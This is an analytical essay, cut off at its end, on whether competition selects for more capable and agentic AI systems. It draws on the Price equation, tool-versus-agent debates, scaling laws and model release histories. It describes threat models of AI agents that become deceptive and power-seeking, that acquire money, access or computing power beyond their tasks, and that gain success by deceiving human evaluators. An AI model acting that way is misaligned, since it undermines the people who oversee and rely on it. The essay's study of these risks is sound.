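# Does competition select for more capable and more agentic AI systems?

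## The claim and how to test it

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) compete for customers and investment, and their systems differ in what they can do. According to a common argument about catastrophic risk from AI, developers will therefore build the most capable systems they can, and customers will adopt them, because anyone who settles for less will fall behind rivals. Planning over long periods and working without supervision make a system more useful, so on this argument those traits will spread too, whether or not anyone wants them for their own sake. In some versions, the systems that spread also tend to gather money, computing power and influence.

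*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) presents the argument as a speculative story. Firms first give AI systems small jobs and check the output carefully. After months in which nothing needs correcting, they drop the checks to save effort. Later they replace detailed instructions with open-ended goals, and give the systems access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Firms that hold out lose to firms that go along, and "corporations with less capable designs will copy more capable designs". The winning agents tend to be deceptive and power-seeking. The story is hard to test because it combines several claims, and evidence for one can easily be mistaken for evidence for another. For example, strong sales of a new model don't show that it hoards resources.

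### Capability, propensity and traits that come along

Capability is what a system can do when given a task, as measured by its success on that task. Propensity is what it tends to do when it is free to choose. An AI model might be able to open a brokerage account but never do so unless told to, so testing whether it can do this would not show how often it does so unprompted.

Agentic traits include pursuing a goal over many steps, planning ahead, acting without step-by-step approval, and obtaining the means to the goal. A station clerk who is asked how to reach Lisbon by Friday reads out the timetable. A good personal assistant compares routes, gets the traveller's passport number and card details so that she can book, buys the ticket, and rebooks when she hears of a strike on Thursday. An AI agent works like the assistant, taking actions through software tools over many steps, while a tool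 AI only answers or advises and leaves every action to a person. Agentic traits are a little awkward to measure together because planning is mostly a capability, while acting without approval also depends on permission. A customer can buy a system that plans well and still require it to get approval before it acts.

A correlated response is a change in one trait caused by selection for another trait that tends to occur with it. For example, a basketball coach who picks players for their height also ends up with players who have large feet, even though he didn't consider foot size. The argument about AI relies on this idea in its last step, where a tendency to seek resources is supposed to come with the traits that customers pay for.

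### Four propositions

Taken apart, the argument consists of four propositions:

1. Deployment follows capability.
2. The capabilities that pay include long-horizon planning and autonomy.
3. These traits spread because of selection, meaning that people or processes keep, copy or use the systems that have them more than the systems that lack them.
4. A disposition to acquire resources comes with them.

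If deployment follows capability, then among models sold at the same time and at similar prices, those with higher scores on independent tests should gain users, and developers should release their strongest models about as soon as they have them. The proposition is weakened if customers stay with a weaker model because it is cheaper, faster or easier to control, or if a developer finishes a strong model and holds it back. Capability also needs a measure other than sales, or the proposition becomes true by definition. A jump in use after a launch is rather weak evidence, because a new model often differs from an old one in price and publicity as well as capability. Hendrycks himself lists cheapness and reliability among the reasons firms will delegate work to AI, and a market that rewarded low prices above all could well move towards small, less capable models.

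Whether planning and autonomy give AI systems a competitive advantage depends on demand. The claim would gain support if customers paid more for systems that finish long jobs unattended and actually granted those systems the permissions they need. It would lose support if most paid use consisted of short answers, or if a set of narrow tools, with a person approving each step, did the same work at no greater cost. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) accepts a similar test of its own argument. It gives three reasons to expect AI systems that make plans in pursuit of objectives and understand how power would affect those plans: such systems are useful, the available training techniques may push developers towards them, and the traits may emerge as by-products of sophistication. The paper puts the most weight on usefulness, and acknowledges that it would be "a substantial source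 of comfort" if such systems proved not to be uniquely useful for some of the work people want done.

The claim that competition selects for more autonomous models is hard to show. Supporting evidence would be usage data for individual models, with each model's traits measured, in which more autonomous models gain on less autonomous ones sold alongside them. If instead every developer adds autonomy to its next model at about the same time and market shares hardly move, the trait has spread through developers' choices rather than selection. The difference matters because developers who all chose to add a trait can choose to leave it out, but under selection one developer's restraint achieves little if customers move to a rival's model.

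*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes power-seeking as a tendency to preserve options and acquire resources that help with a goal, whatever the goal is, and adds that a system can behave this way without a human-like wish for power. The thesis that many different goals give reason to pursue the same means is called instrumental convergence. Tests would support the proposition if models, left free to choose, took more access, money or computing power than the task required, and if more capable or more agentic models did so more often. A flat or falling rate would count against it. The same overview cites a simulated game of hide-and-seek in which the hiding agents learned to grab movable blocks and lock them into barriers. These agents did obtain the means to a goal, but the blocks were useful for little except hiding, and the worry concerns resources that can serve many later goals.

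A common definition of selfishness would make the fourth proposition nearly impossible to refute. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) defines selfish traits as those that expand AI systems' influence at the expense of humans. Its examples include a system that automates a task and leaves people jobless, even though it has no notion of what a human is. Under this definition, showing that a system was successfully deployed would be most of the proof. Only the narrower reading, in which selfishness means a propensity to acquire, is worth testing.

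### Where selection can act

Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, breaks any case of selection into four elements: the unit that competes, the arena in which it competes, the character of interest, and the target, or the quantity that counts as success. In the case of AI, the market is only one of several arenas.

| Point of selection | What competes | Who or what decides | What counts as success |
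|---|---|---|---|
| Training signal | Ways of behaving within one model | A scoring rule that the developer sets | A high score, which makes the behaviour more frequent |
| Release | Finished models inside a company | The developer | Going on sale |
| Customer's choice | Models on the market | Buyers and users | Share of use |
| Internal deployment | Models that staff can use, before or without release | The developer's staff | Share of the company's own work |
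| Parent of the next model | Candidate models to build on | The developer's researchers | Descendants |

The pressures at these points can conflict. A training signal that rewards finished tasks and gives no credit for asking permission may make a model more autonomous before any customer sees it. The developer may then decline to release the model that would have sold best. Internal deployment needs its own row because a model that never goes on sale can still help build its successors.

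### The Price equation

In the 1970s George Price, a chemist who had turned to evolutionary theory, published an equation that splits any change in an average into a part due to selection and a part due to everything else. In words: the change in the mean of a trait equals the covariance of the trait with success, plus the average change in the trait between parents and their descendants, weighted by the parents' success, with both parts divided by mean success. In symbols:

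Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

For AI models, z is a model's trait value, such as the length of task it can handle, and w is its growth factor, which is its use in the next period divided by its use now. Δz is the change in z from a model to its successor. A bar and E both denote averages over the population, with each model weighted by its share of use. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive when models with more of the trait tend to be the ones whose use grows faster.

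The derivation takes a few lines, as Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, shows. Let q be a model's share of use now, and q′ the share that the model and its descendants have later. The average moves from Σqz to Σq′z′. Subtract one from the other, add and take away Σq′z, and the change becomes

Δz̄ = Σ(q′ − q)z + Σq′(z′ − z)

The first sum contains only changes in share and the second only changes in the trait. Since q′ = qw/w̄, the first sum equals Cov(w, z)/w̄ and the second equals E(w Δz)/w̄. The share q′ always belongs to the ancestor, so if a company retires a model and moves its customers to a successor, use of the successor counts as the old model's offspring, even if the two behave very differently.

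The equation is useful here because it gives "selection" an exact meaning and counts everything else separately. Some theorists call it empty, and Van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the footballer's remark that the way to win is to score one more goal than the opponent. Gardner replies that a child learning football needs exactly that information. The critics are right that the equation cannot be used to forecast, and this year's growth factors do not determine next year's.

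### A worked example

Three hypothetical models account for 50, 30 and 20 percent of use. They can complete tasks that take a skilled person 1, 4 and 8 hours, respectively. Over a year, their use is multiplied by 0.8, 1.0 and 1.5.

The mean task length at the start is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.3 hours. The mean growth factor is 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.0, so the new shares are 40, 30 and 30 percent, and the new mean is 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.3 × 8 = 4.0 hours. No model changed, so the second term is zero and the whole rise of 0.7 hours is the covariance term.

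The same arithmetic applies to correlated responses. Suppose that the three models, when the choice is left to them, request access they do not need on 2, 2 and 10 percent of tasks. The average over all use rises from 3.6 to 4.4 percent, even though no customer chose a model for this trait. If instead the one-hour model has the 10 percent rate and the other two have 2 percent, the same growth factors lower the average from 6.0 to 5.2 percent. Selection for long tasks can therefore raise or lower the unwanted trait, depending on which models have more of it, and finding out which requires measuring the models.

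Designers can cancel a shift by editing the successors, which changes the second term. If each of the three developers replaces its model with one that handles tasks 0.7 hours shorter, the second term is −0.7 and the mean stays at 3.3 hours. The developer of the eight-hour model could also cancel the shift alone, but because its model and successor have 30 percent of use by the end of the year, it would have to cut the successor to about 5.7 hours. That company would then lose sales of the product that was growing fastest, quite possibly because of the trait it would be cutting. Needless access requests are a more hopeful case. If no customer pays for them, a developer can train them out without losing sales, provided that the training does not damage the abilities customers do pay for.

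All this assumes that people do the editing. In Harris's (2026) model, from *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, AI systems instead design their own successors, and people decide only how much computing power each line of descent receives. People then control w but no longer directly control Δz. Success need not rise over time, but it converges on the highest reachable value if it has an upper bound and every system has at least some fixed minimum chance of producing a locked copy of itself. If deceiving human evaluators adds to a system's success on top of its real ability, evolution in the model increases both deception and ability. Harris suggests allocating computing power by performance on well-defined tasks instead of by human judgement. The model includes neither communication between AI systems nor successors that adapt to what people do.

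### Why a rising average does not prove selection

The mean in the example could have reached 4.0 hours in other ways. All three rows below start from the same models and shares.

| | Growth factors | Change in each successor | Selection term | Second term | New mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection alone | 0.8, 1.0, 1.5 | None | +0.7 | 0 | 4.0 hours |
| Redesign alone | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | +0.7 hours | 0 | +0.7 | 4.0 hours |
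| Redesign against selection | 1.2, 1.0, 0.5 | +1.4 hours | −0.7 | +1.4 | 4.0 hours |

In the last row, customers are moving away from the long-task models, but the average still rises because every developer's next model can handle longer tasks.

Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, made this point with simulated singers. Each run had 1,000 singers over 20 generations. Every learner copied five singers from the previous generation, and the trait tracked was how unpredictable the songs were. In one run, simple songs attracted more learners. In another, learners chose their teachers at random but forgot details and filled the gaps with something more obvious. In a third, complex songs attracted more learners, but forgetting had a stronger effect. Songs grew simpler in all three runs, along almost identical curves.

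Nettle explains that biologists can usually infer selection from a trend because DNA is copied faithfully and mutation is random with respect to function, which keeps the second term near zero. The second term may not be near zero in human culture, and it is even less likely to be in AI development, because developers choose the direction in which they change each successor.

Competition may still cause the redesign. A developer who expects customers to pay for autonomy will build it in before any customer has chosen anything, and the result appears in the equation's second term. Selection may also act one level down. Frank notes that one can apply the equation again inside its own second term, as biologists do for individuals within groups. A change that looks like redesign at the level of the market may be selection within the company, among training runs or among behaviors that the training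 signal scored. A claim that selection spread a trait therefore has to specify the level at which selection acted.

Telling the three rows apart requires a record of each model's share of use over time, a measure of the trait in each model, and knowledge of which model descends from which. Descent may be the hardest to establish, because developers can train a new model on the output of several older ones or borrow a method from a rival. Nettle quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith as saying of such cases that with too many parents, there are no parents at all. A chart of the best test score at each date shows only the trait, and only for the top models.

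## 2008 to 2022: would tools give way to agents?

Before 2022 there were almost no general-purpose AI agents on the market, so nobody could measure whether customers would pay for planning and autonomy. Writers instead argued about whether people who learned to build AI far more capable than themselves would design software that advises or software that acts. They also argued about whether competition would turn advisers into agents if people built advisers first.

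### Advice as the default

Karnofsky (2012) argued for AI advisers in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He was then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and the essay explained why he would not recommend the Singularity Institute, a charity that worked on the safety of future AI. One of his objections was that its supporters assumed AI systems would be agents. They often referred him to a 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro, which defined an artificial intelligence as a system with goals that it tries to accomplish by acting in the world.

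Karnofsky's counterexample was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ignore it or change a setting. He described tools and agents as programs that both begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed body of data. A tool then reports that action, with its likely consequences and the alternatives, while an agent carries it out. A programmer who can separate the two steps can choose whether the program reports the action or takes it, and Karnofsky thought that nearly all existing software allowed this. IBM's Watson, which had competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could have listed its top candidate answers with a score for each. He concluded that a tool should be "our default picture" of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant a computer vastly more intelligent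 than humans in every relevant way.

This shows what people could build, but not what they would choose under competition. Karnofsky considered the objection that people would launch agents to outrace other teams. He answered that they would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety, and that the remedy was security measures to stop them. That may be good advice, but it is no reason to expect restraint. He also acknowledged that owners could give a tool more autonomy in collecting data, skipping human review of steps that had proved reliable. Hendrycks's story about firms that stop checking their AI systems relies on much the same process.

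### From reporting to acting

A year earlier, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) had debated the idea by email. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped create Skype, objected that anyone could connect a powerful question-answering system to a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queries it for the next action and then carries out the answer. In his example, the query was which data to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky wrote out his tool as a few lines of code. A loop predicts the outcome of every possible action, scores it and keeps track of the best action, which the last line displays. He agreed that turning this into an agent was probably trivial.

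Karnofsky and Tallinn disagreed about whether people would let software act on its own. Karnofsky expected them to do so only once they were very confident it was safe. Tallinn suggested that if several groups had such systems, each would be under enormous pressure to cut the time its system spent waiting for a person. Karnofsky accepted this but thought it hardly mattered, because the first reckless owner would probably have won already using only the tool's advice. By the end, Tallinn gave less than a 10 percent chance that the first AGI would be a tool without side effects and that nobody would use it to create another kind of AGI. He summarised Karnofsky's estimate as above 99 percent, and Karnofsky let that stand as roughly right.

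Armstrong argued in *Tools want to become agents* that a tool's own advice could lead its owner to turn it into an agent. Suppose someone asks a very capable tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources she has. The tool is one of those resources, and perhaps the most effective, so for almost any goal the best plan is to turn it into an agent with that goal. This need not be explicit in the plan, which could be for the owner to consult the tool constantly and do whatever it recommends. Similarly, a management consultant asked how to rescue a company may sincerely recommend hiring a consultant to run it.

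Readers objected that Google Maps doesn't give directions to Timbuktu when someone asks the way to Tunbridge Wells, and that a tool told to do something finite and then stop would stop. Armstrong replied that a tool can suggest a plan and stop, and the plan can still be one that makes it an agent. The two sides seem to have had different software in mind. A route planner searches only over roads, so it can't suggest making itself an agent. Armstrong's argument needs a program that searches over open-ended plans and whose model of the world includes itself. Even then, the program can rank a plan first without wanting it, and a person still has to accept the plan. The remaining point is mostly about owners, who will often benefit from advice to delegate more.

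### The cost of a person in the loop

Gwern (2016), in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, set out the economic case at length. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer, begins with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. Speeding up one part of a process helps less and less, because the remaining parts come to take up most of the time. If a person accounts for half of the delay in a high-frequency trading system, even infinitely fast software can only double the system's speed. In general, if a person takes up a fraction h of the time and the software becomes s times faster, the whole process becomes

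1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

times faster, which can never exceed 1/h.

Suppose a job takes ten hours, nine for the software and one for a human reviewer. Dropping the reviewer saves 10 percent of the time. If the software becomes nine times faster, the job takes two hours, and dropping the reviewer saves half. Faster software therefore gives the firm more reason to remove the reviewer, even though she works as fast as before.

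A person can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later players, who were not grandmasters, mostly picked among moves that programs suggested. Gwern writes that from about 2007, human mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided games, and that the human contribution has since shrunk largely to preparing openings.

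Gwern concludes that people will prefer agents unless the agents are "considerably worse", as the unreliable language-model agents of the early 2020s often were. Regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow adoption, but Gwern thinks the pressure to use agents remains. Firms might fear cases like one the essay itself describes, in which faulty software caused the trading firm Knight Capital heavy losses before its staff could work out what was wrong.

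The argument is convincing where speed is an advantage and results are easy to check, as in trading or chess. It is weaker for decisions that people make rarely. If a company's directors spend two days choosing a plan that software then carries out over 90 days, removing the directors saves about 2 percent of the time. Drexler (2019) relies on this difference in *Reframing Superintelligence*. He argues that speed is often critical in tactical actions but quality matters more in strategic planning, and that a system able to make excellent decisions could instead suggest excellent options. He expects senior decision makers to keep their authority. But his argument covers only the choice of strategy. Software that carries out a plan for 90 days is already an agent, so Drexler and Gwern could both be right if firms delegate months of work to software but still choose the goals themselves.

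### Does intelligence require action?

Gwern also makes a more ambitious claim, that tools will be less intelligent than agents. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, had suggested something similar in 2008, writing that even a machine built only to answer questions would need goals to decide how to think. Gwern's proposed explanation is that a neural network makes better use of its computing power if it can choose which parts of an input to concentrate on and how long to keep working. It learns faster if it can choose its training examples, and it can learn things that no existing dataset contains if it can run experiments. Gwern counts all these choices as actions, which reinforcement learning (training by reward) can improve.

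A toy problem shows how large the gain can be. A program has to find a cut-off point between 0 and 1, and can test whether any number lies above or below it. With random numbers, it needs on the order of 1,000 tests to locate the point to within a thousandth, but if it always tests the middle of the remaining interval, it needs only ten, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. For a permitted error of ε, choosing the tests reduces their number from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε). Gwern's best-known example is AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go that reached professional strength by learning to predict human moves, and superhuman strength by playing against itself.

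Most of these choices, though, take place inside the machine or during its training. A translation program that chooses which words to concentrate on is still a tool, because a person decides what to do with the translation. AlphaGo could learn by playing against itself and then only advise a human player. Such examples suggest that the best tools will come from training by trial and error, but they don't show that customers must let the finished product act. The case for letting it act is stronger when the missing information is in a laboratory or on a website, because a system that can't get it will give worse answers.

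Gwern adds a short proof that an agent can always match a tool, since it can choose to do nothing but answer questions. The proof assumes that the ability to act requires no extra resources, but Gwern admits that agents are harder to build and can require much more computing power to train.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, questioned the link between action and intelligence after GPT-3.5, the language model behind the first version of ChatGPT, was released. He granted that people would build useful agents and that not every system needs a human in the loop. But he argued that most of the intelligence comes from training a very large model to predict static data. In his account, developers use 99.9 percent of the computation to train this predictor, and a light "adapter" then turns it into a chatbot.

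That is good evidence against the idea that learning from static data must produce poor intelligence, but much weaker evidence that tools will stay competitive. If a light adapter is enough to make a chatbot, another might be enough to make an agent, much as Tallinn expected of his master program. Developers can also change the split, and they will spend more on reinforcement learning if that is profitable. Even training only on prediction may not prevent agency. In a later addition to the essay, Gwern reports being struck by how well GPT-3, an earlier model, could imitate agents after training only to predict text.

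### Many services or one agent

Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed that general intelligence could come from many systems with bounded tasks, an arrangement he called comprehensive AI services. Some services would build new ones as needed. A translation service might draw on deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, but its job would end when it had produced the text. It would not need the ability to improve itself, because a separate development process would make the next version and test it before release. That process could also pool experience from every copy in use, as a maker of self-driving cars can learn from millions of miles of driving a day.

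The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Gwern quotes, had objected that a modern economy contains too many tasks for people to write special-purpose software for each, and that some tasks would change before the software was finished. Drexler's model deals with this by automating software development too. He argues that AGI agents offer "no compelling value" beyond what the services already provide.

He includes agents as one class of product, built for stable and limited tasks, and Gwern's trading program would fit that class. The disagreement is over whether anyone will pay for a single system that takes on any task that comes up. One likely customer is a person who wants more money and would rather tell one system to earn it than choose from a catalogue of services.

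Services might also act together as an agent. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a company that automates its chief executive's long-term planning with four systems. One predicts how a plan would affect earnings, and another generates plans that score well on that prediction. A third predicts whether a panel of human judges would consider a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks for further systems. Together the four systems try to maximise the company's lawful earnings, though none of them has that goal by itself. The company could give one of the jobs to a person, which Carlsmith considers a useful check. But he also expects people to slow the process more as the other parts speed up, so the company faces the same pressure as the trading firm. Drexler himself says the conditions for avoiding emergent agent-like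 behaviour need further study.

### Planning that nobody ordered

The most important of Carlsmith's three reasons to expect AI systems that plan is that planning is useful, which overlaps with Gwern's economic case. People who launch a product or run an experiment rarely get many attempts, so it helps to work out the consequences of an action before taking it. Answering a hard question may also require planning what data to gather and which line of reasoning to follow. Unlike Karnofsky, Carlsmith therefore allows that a system that can only answer questions may be a planner, but he doesn't count a system that writes a business plan on request without using it to pursue an objective.

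The other two reasons would apply even if no one wanted a planner, so a survey of what customers want would miss them. First, developers lack training data for many useful tasks, and may find it cheapest to train one broadly capable planner and then adjust it to each job. Carlsmith compares this to a market for tables in which the only cheap wood is flammable, so carpenters make flammable tables even if their customers would pay more for fire-resistant ones. This is a correlated response, since buyers select for tables and also get flammability. Second, planning could arise as a by-product if heavy training on a task such as predicting text led a model to plan internally, perhaps without its designers being able to tell.

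Carlsmith also gives reasons for doubt. Many tasks, such as translating languages or classifying proteins, do not seem to require planning, and specialised systems may get by with less of it. The dangers of agents may also steer developers towards other designs. He also thinks people have a poor record of predicting which abilities AI will need for a task from the ones humans use. For example, it was unclear whether the systems that wrote complex code or played the strategy game StarCraft planned at all, though one might have expected both tasks to require high-level planning. This should lower confidence in the argument from usefulness, which starts from how people get things done.

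### How much agency would customers want?

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, argued in 2022 that economic pressure favours a moderate amount of agency, not the greatest possible amount. In an example she has used, a couple wants their wedding planner to handle the flowers and music, but not to start resolving family quarrels to improve the seating arrangement. AI Impacts' *How large are economic incentives for agentic AI over tool AI?*, a one-sentence entry that Grace last edited in 2024, grants that systems which pursue preferences will often be more commercially desirable than tools. The two views are compatible, because a market can reward some agency without rewarding ever more of it.

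One reply is that couples restrict the planner to weddings because most planners would handle family quarrels badly. If they knew one who was also excellent with families and finances, they might ask her to do much more, and the limits on her job would loosen as her competence grew. This is probably true of many limits, but not all. Some couples would not want even a gifted mediator to call an estranged father without asking them, because they regard that decision as their own. Customers might likewise pay for more skill at the tasks they set, but not for initiative beyond them. Grace's objection therefore does little to weaken the case that customers will demand long-horizon planning. It is a stronger objection to the idea that this demand will favour systems with open-ended goals.

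### Predictions that later events could check

- May 2011, Tallinn: groups with rival systems will be under strong pressure to cut the time those systems spend waiting for people.
- June 2011, Karnofsky: people will connect AI to the means of acting only when they are very confident that it is safe. Developers who release agents while warning that they are unreliable would count against this.
- 2016, Gwern: buyers will prefer agents to tools unless the agents are considerably worse. The US military will also move towards fully autonomous drones, despite its promises to keep a person in control.
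- 2019, Drexler: senior decision makers will keep strategic choices for themselves, even where AI systems could make those choices well.
- 2022, Carlsmith: there is about a 65 percent chance that highly capable AI systems which plan, and which understand what power would do for their plans, will be feasible and affordable to develop before 2070. If people do build them, many systems without these properties will exist alongside them.
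- 2022, Grace: demand will favour systems with some agency over pure tools, and also over systems with very high agency.
- After the release of GPT-3.5, Barak: training on static data will remain hard to beat as a way of turning computation into intelligence. Large gains from shifting computation to reinforcement learning would count against this.

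## 2019 to 2024: capable language models and unreliable agents

Between 2019 and 2024, most general-purpose AI products were language models, which predict how a text continues. They were tools in Karnofsky's sense, because a person read the answer and decided what to do with it. Developers also tried to turn them into agents, but at the end of 2024 the agents still failed at most long tasks. Gwern had predicted that buyers would prefer agents unless the agents were considerably worse than tools, and they were considerably worse for nearly all of this period. The period is therefore a better test of other predictions than of Gwern's. These are that strong models reach the market as soon as they exist and, as Karnofsky expected, that people let AI act only once they are confident it is safe.

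### Why developers competed on size

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −log(probability) over the tokens that actually came next, so better predictions mean a lower loss. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. When there was plenty of training text, the loss depended on the number of parameters N as follows, with N_c a constant:

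L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

Doubling the parameters therefore multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. At this rate, halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters. Similar formulas held for the amount of text and for computing power, while the shape of the network hardly mattered. The gains are small but predictable, so a company could train a series of small models and extrapolate from their losses to estimate the loss of a much larger model before paying to train it.

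Kaplan and colleagues also calculated that a developer with ten times the computing power should make the model about 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers largely followed this advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, and by early 2022 the largest comparable model had 530 billion, though both were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens of text.

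The advice turned out to be wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at the AI company DeepMind and fitted the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where D is the number of training tokens and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because nobody can fully predict text. The other two terms are the penalties for a model that is too small and for too little training. Training takes about C = 6ND arithmetic operations, so with C fixed, a larger model has to make do with less text. Substituting D = C/(6N) and setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives

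αA/N^α = βB/D^β, and so N ∝ C^(β/(α+β))

The fitted α and β were nearly equal, so model size (N) and training data (D) should both grow roughly as the square root of compute (C). The team's three methods gave exponents for model size of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, compared with 0.73 in the earlier work by Kaplan's group. That group had relied mostly on very small models, and on a training schedule that made short runs look worse than necessary. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, questioned the confidence intervals in the DeepMind paper.

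To check the result, Hoffmann's team trained a model called Chinchilla with the same computing power as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text, while Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better across a wide range of tests, and scored 67.5 percent on a broad multiple-choice exam, more than seven points above Gopher. It was also much cheaper to run. Some developers have since trained small models on even more text than the formula recommends, because small models are cheap to use.

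The scaling laws gave developers something to compete on, first model size and then total computing power, but they forecast only a model's loss, not how much customers will pay for it or whether it will be able to plan. The laws spread through published papers. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, has said that its ethics board discussed whether publishing the Chinchilla result would help less careful firms build more powerful models. DeepMind went ahead partly because other people already knew the result. Developers who read the formula could all change their next model at about the same time, and in the Price equation that kind of change belongs to the second term, not to selection among models.

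### General ability from predicting text

Before GPT-3, a developer who wanted a model to answer questions or classify reviews usually had to collect thousands of labelled examples and retrain the model on them. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) showed in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that GPT-3 could often do new tasks without this retraining. They trained it only to predict the next token, then gave it each task by writing an instruction in the prompt, sometimes with a few dozen worked examples, without changing its parameters. On a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3 percent with only the instruction and 71.2 percent with examples, which matched or beat models trained specially for the test under the same conditions. It could do three-digit arithmetic and use an invented word after seeing one definition. But it had trouble with questions such as whether cheese melts in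 the fridge, and it did little better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences.

This is strong evidence that a system can become generally capable without acting, at least up to the level of GPT-3. It fits Barak's account, in which most of the intelligence comes from learning to predict static data. It also partly answers Bostrom's objection to Drexler, that an economy has too many tasks for anyone to write software for each, because a single model could take on many of them while remaining only a tool.

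Brown and colleagues did not expect prediction alone to be enough. They wrote that useful systems such as virtual assistants "might be better thought of as taking goal-directed actions", and suggested learning the goal from people or training further with reinforcement learning.

### Stronger models that stayed in the laboratory

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, then its strongest model and the predecessor of GPT-3, in four sizes. It released only the smallest, with 124 million parameters, because it worried that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. OpenAI released the next two sizes in May and August, and the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

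OpenAI's staff spent those nine months watching online forums, where they found people talking about misuse but little sign that anyone was attempting it, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). Meanwhile, students at two universities had replicated GPT-2. One of them decided not to publish his version, but another group published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that keeping a model secret offers little protection once motivated people can rebuild it. GPT-2 wasn't a commercial product, so OpenAI lost little by waiting, and the case is better evidence of how long one developer's restraint can last than of what firms do when sales are at stake.

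Google, which had more at stake, described a chatbot called Meena in early 2020 and claimed it was better than any other. MIT Technology Review's *Google says its new chatbot Meena is the best in the world* reports that Meena scored 79 percent on Google's own measure of whether replies were sensible and specific, compared with 56 percent for a prize-winning rival and 86 percent for people. Google declined to offer a public demonstration until it had checked the model for safety and bias.

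Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* reports that two of the researchers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, then pushed for a release and tried to get the chatbot, by then called LaMDA, into Google's voice assistant. Executives refused several times, at least once saying that it did not meet the company's safety and fairness standards. In May 2021 the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, showed the public two prerecorded conversations instead. De Freitas and Shazeer left later that year to found a chatbot company. Google considered a release in May 2022 but decided against it after an engineer, Blake Lemoine, caused controversy inside the company by concluding that LaMDA was sentient.

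After OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Pichai and Google's head of AI still told staff that the company had to move conservatively because of the "reputational risk", according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*. But on 6 February 2023, Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, and said that it wanted testers to have it even if it wasn't perfect. Hassabis told Fulterer (2023), in *Deepmind founder Demis Hassabis*, that Google and DeepMind had been working on such systems without releasing them, and that the public's enthusiasm had surprised him. He found it inelegant to rely on more computing power and data, but said DeepMind would build on this approach too because it gave the best results.

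It is hard to tell whether LaMDA was better than ChatGPT. Most of the people who say it was worked on it, and a Google spokesman replied that a research prototype is a long way from a reliable product. The comparison between Chinchilla and GPT-3 is clearer. Chinchilla beat GPT-3 by a wide margin in DeepMind's tests, but in 2022 customers could pay to use GPT-3 and not Chinchilla.

Google's caution seems to have had a commercial motive as well as an ethical one. Search advertising brought in most of its parent company's 2022 revenue of nearly $283 billion, and an embarrassing chatbot could damage that business, while OpenAI had no such business to protect. *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor* reports that Gaurav Nemade, LaMDA's first product manager, said fear of bad publicity was the main obstacle and that Google would have held the technology back without pressure from OpenAI.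 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin broadly agreed when he spoke at Stanford in 2025. Stanford eCorner's *Google Origins and AI Futures* quotes him as saying that the company "for sure messed up" by investing too little, and Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin* quotes him as adding that it was "too scared to bring it to people".

Deployment tracked capability rather poorly for about three years, and much more closely once a rival had released a popular product. This suggests that competition affects when firms release the systems they already have. It also means that a firm with little to lose can determine when other firms release theirs.

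### A small model that people preferred

GPT-3 was awkward to use because it was trained to continue text. A user who typed a question might get back more similar questions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained it to follow instructions instead. A team of 40 contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. Finally, it used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers scored well with the reward model. OpenAI called the result InstructGPT.

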